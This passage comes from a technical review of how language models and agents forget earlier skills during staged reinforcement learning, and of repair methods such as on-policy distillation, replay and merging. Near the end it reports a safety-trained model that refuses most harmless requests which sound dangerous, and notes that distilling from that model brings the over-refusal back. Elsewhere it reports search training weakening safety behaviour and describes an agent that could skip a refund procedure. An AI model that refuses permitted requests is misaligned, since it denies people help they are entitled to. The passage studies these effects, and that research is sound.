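The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, so their product can change $W_0$ in only a limited number of directions. The researchers removed one part of the method at a time to find out why the model forgot so little.

| Set-up | Forgetting (points) | Final success on training tasks | Success on tasks never trained |
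|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.3 | 81.2% | 57.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 29.9% | 1.1% |
| Without LoRA | 40.9 | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| 12-million-parameter network | 11.4 | 13.1% | 0.0% |

Removing any one of the three led to a collapse. The small network's figure of 11.4 understates its decline, because the measure counts only what a model loses on a task after training on it. The network's average success had fallen 54 points from its level before the sequence began.

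The run without LoRA still used reinforcement learning, which researchers studying language models have often credited with preventing forgetting. In this experiment, reinforcement learning alone wasn't enough to prevent it.

Hu and colleagues explain the effect of model size with the same geometry that Wang and colleagues use to explain interference. In a space with billions of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so an update for a new task should barely disturb earlier skills. They tested this by measuring how strongly the new task's gradient pointed in directions that the old tasks were sensitive to. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one, which supports their explanation. Their measure is also a better test of interference than the angle between two updates, because an update can be at right angles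 to an earlier one and still change weights that the earlier skill depends on.

It is less clear why LoRA helped. With a much higher limit on the number of directions, LoRA changed the weights in about as many directions per layer as full training did (303 compared with 325), yet forgetting was only 0.6 points. The researchers point out that full training changed some layers far more than others. But its changes were also about ten times as large in total as LoRA's, so either difference could explain why LoRA reduced forgetting.

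### Distance from the starting model

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy on a new task while leaving the model in very different places. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that forgetting depends on how far the model has moved. It measures the distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_\theta$ the trained one, a common form is

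$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right].$$

One of its experiments uses images of handwritten digits. The model answers with a number, which counts as correct if it and the digit shown are both even or both odd. Suppose the starting model, shown an even digit, answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% of the time, and odd numbers otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both "4" and "8", so it might end with 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". This model is always right, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.22. Supervised fine-tuning on examples all labeled "8" also produces a model that is always right, but its divergence is 1.61, about seven times as large.

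The difference arises because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already gives, so the model tends to end up with a solution near its starting point.

*RL's Razor* found that a single curve related forgetting to KL divergence for both training methods. The researchers measured the divergence on the new task, so a developer could estimate forgetting without testing every old skill. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends the measure for this reason and reports an R² of 0.96, meaning that KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

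*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relationship between distance and forgetting. Across all the models, methods and datasets, the correlation was 0.52 (R² = 0.27), and some models moved further than others but forgot less. GRPO again moved the model less than supervised fine-tuning and caused less forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when the training examples came from reinforcement learning, so forgetting seems to depend partly on how unfamiliar the examples are to the model, not just on the fact that it is copying them.

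Distance can't fully explain the results in *ACLArena* either. The token test showed that the last stage moved the model further from where it was after the mathematics stage, yet its mathematics improved. A single number for distance also doesn't indicate which skill will get worse.

### Obeying a word limit after training on answers

The most relevant question for staged agents is whether a model still follows instructions after long training that rewards only outcomes. *ACLArena*'s mathematics stage is a small direct test, because it rewarded correct answers and contained no instruction-following tasks. IFEval scores fell by 2.7 points and IFBench scores rose by 2.7. This is limited evidence about forgetting, though, because an untrained base model has little instruction-following ability to lose.

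*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark for models already trained heavily on reasoning. It adds one to three constraints to each of 420 mathematics prompts, such as using no commas, answering in Chinese or ending with a given phrase. The stricter score counts a response only if it meets every constraint, while the looser score gives partial credit, such as two-thirds for meeting two out of three.

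The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in 50.7% of its responses. Model size predicted scores poorly, since a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 41.4% and Qwen3-4B scored 44.0%. Fu and colleagues also compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models built on the same base, and the reasoning models did worse on IFEval and on a second instruction benchmark.

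They conclude that both supervised and reinforcement training for reasoning make models worse at following instructions, especially when the models reason at length. They attribute this to the distance that a long chain of reasoning puts between the instruction and the final answer. Limiting the length of the reasoning helped the models follow instructions but made them worse at mathematics. If they are right about the cause, part of the problem arises while the model is answering and can occur even if the model hasn't forgotten anything.

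It is hard to tell how much harm a particular stage did by comparing released models, because they differ in many ways. One pair comes closer to a before-and-after test, since DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The original model met all the constraints on 17.1% of the prompts and DeepScaleR on 14.5%, a difference of 11 prompts. On the same problems without constraints, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 58.1%. The direction of these changes supports Fu and colleagues, but the loss in instruction following is small, and the original model already followed instructions badly.

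The first Nemotron-Cascade pipeline is the main evidence that the skill can last, since its IFEval scores barely changed through three stages of training on mathematics and code. Its models had just completed a stage devoted to following instructions, whereas most of the models tested on MathIF probably had no comparable stage immediately before their reasoning training. Direct practice may make the skill more durable, as with the agents that had trained in WebShop.

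Researchers still find the tension in newer models. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) observes that reasoning models often struggle with strict instructions, and tries to fix this by merging models without further training. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) uses MathIF to score the reasoning and the final answer separately. Separate scores would be useful for agents too, because an agent might state a plan in its reasoning and then act differently. Later training can also weaken early lessons other than following explicit constraints. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that training models to search weakened safety behaviour they had learned during instruction tuning.

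### Which explanations have been tested

These studies differ in their models, tasks and training methods, so comparing their main results can't show why one model forgot and another did not. Only a few of the proposed causes have support from an experiment that changed the cause and kept most other things the same.

| Possible cause | Most relevant evidence | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | Forgetting in robot models rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points | Yes |
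| A longer second stage | The loss in chat rose from 3.5 to 10.4 points when mathematics training doubled | Yes, in one model |
| Large or uneven updates | Forgetting rose from 0.3 to 40.9 points without LoRA | Partly, because size and unevenness changed together |
| A small model | A 12-million-parameter robot network lost nearly all its skills | Partly, because the networks also differed in other ways |
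| Distance from the starting model | R² of 0.96 in one study and 0.27 in another | Mostly correlation |
| Dissimilar tasks | TextCraft fell by 9.3 points after SearchQA, and WebShop by 1.4 | No |
| Conflicting rewards | Gradients for chat and mathematics often conflicted when mixed | No, not for training in sequence |

The mix of training methods is the best candidate explanation for why *ACLArena*'s results differ from those of Xi and colleagues. *ACLArena* put a supervised step before two of its stages, while Xi and colleagues used reinforcement learning throughout. A fairly simple test would be to skip the supervised step before customer service. The model had already learned the shared tool-call format in the search stage, so it might have been able to start reinforcement learning directly. If it then kept its search and mathematics skills, the supervised step would be the cause of the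 forgetting. If it lost them anyway, the cause would more likely be something about customer service itself.

Supervised training can't be the only cause of forgetting, because Cai and colleagues used only reinforcement learning and the Llama model still lost its chat skill. A conflict between rewards is a reasonable explanation there, since chat and mathematics reward quite different kinds of response. This explanation also matters most for an agent that learns to follow plans first, because following a bad plan works against completing the task. None of these experiments trains on the conflicting rewards in sequence while varying the strength of the conflict, for example by changing the share of bad plans in the second stage.

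## Recovering lost skills or avoiding the sequence: GLM-5 and the alternatives

A developer who expects later stages to damage earlier skills can repair the damage at the end. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University did this with GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from February 2026. Other developers avoid the problem by training on everything at once or by training separate specialists and combining them.

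### A last stage taught by earlier checkpoints

*GLM-5* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. The model trains first on reasoning (mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools), then as an agent on software, terminal and search tasks. The last stage is general training, which includes instruction-following and rewards accuracy, tone and overall quality. This order is nearly the reverse of Nemotron-Cascade 2's.

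The developers write that training on different objectives in sequence can gradually degrade earlier abilities. Their remedy is a final stage of on-policy distillation. The finished model, called the student, responds to prompts from the earlier stages. A checkpoint saved at the end of an earlier stage acts as the teacher and scores every token the student writes. If $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the text so far, the token's advantage is

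$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose an agent looking for an egg finds the fridge empty and writes "go to" followed by one more token. The student gives "microwave" a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gives it 0.15. If the student writes "microwave", the advantage is log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.39, and the update makes that word less likely. If it writes "countertop", to which it gives 0.2 and the teacher 0.7, the advantage is about +1.25. The advantage is zero when both models give the token the same probability. Averaged over the student's choices, the advantage is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher, so training pulls the student toward the teacher.

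Unlike GRPO, distillation doesn't need to compare several attempts at the same prompt, so the model can learn even from prompts on which every attempt fails. GLM-5 therefore samples one response per prompt in this stage, compared with 32 during reasoning training.

*GLM-5* gives no scores from before and after the distillation, so it doesn't show how much the model had forgotten or how much it recovered. It lists the skills to recover as those from fine-tuning, reasoning and general training, so it is unclear whether the agent stage supplied a teacher.

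### What the 52 steps in Nemotron-Cascade 2 measure

Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses the same advantage in a distillation stage partway through its sequence, and Yang and colleagues did measure its effect. The table shows scores on ArenaHard, the test of human preferences.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Preference training | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
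| Preference training | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation took about a third as many steps, and did better on hard prompts and about equally well on creative writing. But its teacher had already been through preference training, which the 52 steps don't include. The comparison shows that a model can quickly acquire a skill from a teacher that already has it. It provides little evidence about recovering a lost skill, because the student had not yet been through a preference stage and so had no trained preference skill to lose.

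A result in mathematics comes closer to testing whether a lost skill can be recovered. Yang and colleagues used the model from after supervised fine-tuning, but before any reinforcement learning, as the mathematics teacher because it was already strong. They note that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can shorten a model's reasoning and hurt its mathematics. Distillation raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0, about the teacher's level, in 30 steps. GRPO on mathematics problems reached 91.0 in 25 steps. The test has 30 problems, so the one-point difference between the methods is about a third of a problem.

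### Abilities that come and go within one run

An agent can lose abilities even when its reward never changes. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent with GRPO for 500 steps and saved 100 checkpoints. The last checkpoint answered 2,808 validation questions correctly, but 4,553 questions, 62% more, had been answered correctly by at least three checkpoints.

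That figure probably exaggerates the forgetting. If a model had an independent 5% chance of answering a question correctly at each checkpoint, it would have an 88% chance of getting it right at least three times in 100 checkpoints. Most people wouldn't say such a model had ever known the answer. Successive checkpoints aren't independent, but the calculation shows how easily lucky answers accumulate.

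A better test is whether old checkpoints can teach the agent anything. Bian and colleagues use the checkpoint with the best validation score as the initial student. They repeatedly choose as its teacher the checkpoint that solves the most problems the student fails, giving extra weight to problems that have stayed unsolved. The student learns only from its own failed attempts, and only on problems where the teacher succeeds more often. This raised average accuracy on seven search benchmarks from 35.6% to 38.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 38.8% to 46.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 47.8% to 50.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model. On ALFWorld, overall success rose from 88.5% to 91.0%, but success on heating tasks fell from 96% to 92%.

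The filters seem essential. On the Natural Questions benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter agent scored 42.1% before distillation, 42.7% after distillation without the filters, and 45.4% with the full method. An older checkpoint is a worse agent overall, so imitating it everywhere loses most of the benefit.

Even with the filters, the repair had side effects. The 4-billion-parameter agent regained correct answers to 60 of 2,000 validation questions but lost them on 45 others. Some of the decline that researchers see after a new stage may be this kind of turnover, which they could estimate by continuing the old stage for the same number of steps.

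### When the answer was right but in the wrong place

Some apparent forgetting isn't a loss of ability. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction-following in that order, using a different specialist teacher for each stage. After the first three stages, the model's score on MuSR, a multiple-choice reasoning test, had fallen by 7.41 points.

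The test's grader reads only a line that contains "answer:". During the mathematics stage, the model had begun putting its final answer in a box, as mathematics datasets usually require, and the grader scored these responses as random guesses. When Qiu read the answers from the boxes, the loss of 7.41 points became a gain of 1.95.

The same change in answer format made the model appear to improve on two other logic tests, whose graders counted only boxed answers. On BBH, the model scored 54.1 after its logic stage, but 61.2 when Qiu also counted answers in the format the logic prompts requested. A researcher using the standard graders would have concluded that mathematics training damaged one kind of reasoning and improved another. This makes it more plausible that format also explains the mathematics score of 0.9 that Cai and colleagues reported after training in one order.

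Format doesn't explain everything. On a set of procedurally generated logic puzzles, the score fell from 43.2 to 30.6 during the code stage, when the model had already adopted the boxed format. Qiu compared several ways to prevent or repair such losses, using an average over 14 benchmarks:

| Method | Teachers the developer must keep | Steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages in sequence, no remedy | The current specialist | 104 | 42.87 |
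| Replay in every stage | The current specialist and the previous model | 174 | 48.95 |
| Recovery stage at the end | A checkpoint from every stage | 139 | 48.64 |
| All specialists teaching at once | Every specialist | 208 | 49.02 |

In the replay runs, every stage after the first includes seven steps on each earlier skill, with the previous stage's model as the teacher. The differences among the last three averages are small enough to be evaluation noise. Longer training doesn't explain recovery's result, since extending training to 174 total steps gave 48.35. In this small model, then, the sequence did lasting harm only when nothing in it protected the earlier skills. But the experiment used only distillation, so it doesn't show what would happen with reinforcement learning stages.

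### Four remedies for one agent

*ACLArena*, whose four-stage agent had lost much of its skill in mathematics and search, offers a direct comparison of remedies after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tried four of them:

- **Distillation** uses the checkpoint from each stage as the teacher for that stage's prompts.
- **Fine-tuning on replayed trajectories** trains the model to copy successful attempts by four specialists, each trained on one skill from the same base model.
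- **Merging** averages the weights of the four stage checkpoints without further training.
- **Separate experts** start from a model fine-tuned on the specialists' trajectories. The researchers freeze it and train a small low-rank adapter for each skill by reinforcement learning. A router then picks the adapter that matches the agent's environment.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (NQ) | Customer service (retail) | Instructions (IFEval) | Mean |
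|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After four stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 | 39.5 |
| Distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 | 44.7 |
| Replayed trajectories | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Merging | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 | 35.0 |
| Separate experts | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 | 47.2 |

Merging and replayed trajectories both improved mathematics and search but gave the model a lower mean score than no remedy did. Distillation recovered most of the lost performance in mathematics and search with little damage elsewhere. Distillation may have been at a disadvantage, because its search teacher scored 45.2, while the specialist that supplied the search trajectories scored 49.9.

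The separate experts did best, but they also had further reinforcement learning in every environment, so their training went beyond recovering lost skills. Keeping the adapters separate stops one skill from overwriting another, but the agent then uses only one adapter at a time. Wang and colleagues haven't tested tasks that need two skills together.

Repairing one skill can damage another. When the researchers used only the search checkpoint to teach the model that had just finished customer-service training, the model's search score rose from 14.6 to 48.4, but its retail score fell from 34.0 to 15.8. They write that the method largely preserved the customer-service skill, but the drop in the retail score doesn't fit that claim. Four of the model's other scores are identical to those in the row for replayed trajectories, which suggests a copying error, so the exact side effects are uncertain.

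Plain distillation failed on this task. The model stopped producing valid output, and every response ran to the length limit. For certain tokens, such as those that end a response, the advantage was around −10, meaning that the teacher gave them about 1/22,000 of the probability the student did, so the student learned not to end its responses. The version that worked adds a term wherever the teacher is uncertain, which encourages the student to keep giving probability to all the tokens the teacher rates as likely.

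### One mixed stage

The most obvious way to avoid forgetting between stages is to train in a single stage. NVIDIA did this for Nemotron 3 Nano and for most of the training of Nemotron 3 Super.

Developers who train in sequence also mix tasks when they can. GLM-5's reasoning stage combines four subjects in roughly equal shares, and its developers report stable gains in all of them. Yang and colleagues mixed tasks in the second stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2 because they saw no interference between the tasks and the responses took similar time to generate and check.

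### Specialists first, one model afterwards

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the best controlled comparison of a sequence with its alternatives. They started from one fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from it, one each in mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering. They then distilled all three specialists into the original fine-tuned model, sending each prompt to the specialist in its subject.

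The researchers scored each method by how much of the specialist's improvement it achieved:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{starting model}}{\text{specialist} - \text{starting model}}.$$

The starting model solved 35.8% of the software tasks, the software specialist 51.2%, and the distilled model 50.4%. The distilled model therefore gained 14.6 points over the starting model, or 95% of the specialist's 15.4-point gain.

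| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, then distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| One mixed reinforcement-learning stage | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Specialists merged by adding their weight changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' attempts | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Stages in sequence | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |

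Training in sequence ranked last, although the model kept the skill it learned first. It trained on instructions, then mathematics, then software, and finished with 98% of the possible gain in instruction-following, more than either mixed training or distillation achieved. Instruction-following also survived later training on mathematics and code in the first Nemotron-Cascade pipeline. Mathematics suffered most, and its score fell during the software stage.

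The low average also depends on how the researchers scored mathematics. The specialist improved on the starting model by only about nine points in mathematics, so small differences in score become large percentages of that gain. On the original scale, the sequence trailed mixed training by three points, about one problem on each of two 30-problem tests. Ma and colleagues tried only one order, so another order might have done better.

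They also report that distillation reached the specialists' level with about 25,000 instruction samples and 30,000 software samples, while mixed training needed at least 150,000 in each subject. Like the 52 steps in Nemotron-Cascade 2, these figures don't include training the teachers.

Their practical argument, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that different teams can train specialists at the same time, each with its own settings, and a failed run in one subject doesn't delay the others. In a sequence, each stage has to wait for the earlier ones, and a fault in an early stage affects everything after it.

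Ma and colleagues used the same method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi. It matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks and fell slightly short on IFBench (66.7 against 68.9) and software repair (73.4 against 74.2). They did not test sequential training at that scale. According to Qiu, DeepSeek-V4 also replaced mixed reinforcement learning with a single distillation stage, but neither its report nor GLM-5's compares the two kinds of pipeline. Wang and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V4 compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary at each position, not just for the token the student wrote, which makes the training signal less noisy. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as another large model trained with several teachers.

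*Open-MOPD* (2026) found that when specialists are combined, the student can learn much more from some teachers than from others, even when every prompt goes to the right one, because subjects with long responses supply most of the tokens. If software attempts average 20,000 tokens and instruction responses average 1,000, training on equal numbers of each gives software 95% of the training signal. Averaging within each response first, as Ma and colleagues do, avoids this. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that results are sensitive to a mismatch between teacher and student, which favours specialists that share a starting model.

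Merging takes even less compute, but its results are contradictory. Ma and colleagues achieved only 33% of the possible gain by averaging the specialists' weights. In Qiu's experiments, a merging method called TIES beat every trained model, with an average score of 52.29. TIES keeps only the largest weight changes and resolves conflicts between them. Qiu points out that the weights of those specialists had changed very little from their common starting point, which is the easiest case for merging.

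### What the developer has to keep

Training again on old rewards requires the old environments and the programs that score the agent's attempts. Distillation doesn't need the scoring programs, but the student still has to act in the old environment so the teacher can score its actions. Developers would have to keep a shop simulator with fifteen tools working, for example, for as long as they want to use its teacher. Fine-tuning on stored attempts doesn't require the environment, but it had the worst effect on instruction-following in *ACLArena*.

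Storing the teachers is a smaller problem. At two bytes per parameter, one GLM-5 checkpoint takes about 1.5 terabytes. Running the teachers requires extra hardware, but Ma and colleagues found that this added almost no time, because the teachers score finished responses while the student generates others.

Qiu's replay needs only one old model, but the number of replay steps grows quickly with the number of stages. At seven steps per earlier skill in every stage, five stages need 70 replay steps, while fifteen would need 735, compared with 315 steps on new skills. A final recovery stage would need only 105 steps for fifteen skills, but it would require all fifteen checkpoints. Both remedies tended to lower the newest skill's score by about a point.

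Bian and colleagues' filters take a lot of computation for a different reason. If one in five of the student's attempts passes them, the system has to generate ten attempts for each one it uses, five by the student and five by the teacher.

### Bringing back behaviour that should have gone

A teacher from an earlier stage restores that stage's faults along with its skills. In Qiu's sequence, the safety specialist complied with only 25% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. After the later instruction stage, the model with no remedy complied with 95%. Recovery and full replay brought compliance back down to between 13% and 27%.

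They also restored useful refusals, so the effect was mixed, and which method looks best depends on the measure. Qiu's main average includes two tests that reward refusing and one that rewards complying. On that average, the recovery stage gained 5.8 points over the plain sequence. With refusal and compliance weighted equally, the gain was 1.1 points, and light replay did better than recovery.

An agent trained to follow plans could have the same problem. Suppose PilotRL's first stage teaches an agent to obey a plan that leaves out the microwave, and its last stage teaches it to heat the egg anyway. When choosing where to go, the finished agent might give "microwave" a probability of 0.8, while the first-stage checkpoint gives it 0.05. Using that checkpoint as a teacher would give the correct move an advantage of −2.8 and push the agent back toward delivering a cold egg.

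Bian and colleagues' filters would prevent this, because they exclude attempts that succeed. But they measure success only by outcome, so they would also exclude attempts in which a customer-service agent succeeds but skips the refund procedure, and the agent would never relearn it. To restore the procedure, a developer would have to filter by adherence, which means keeping the first stage's reward.
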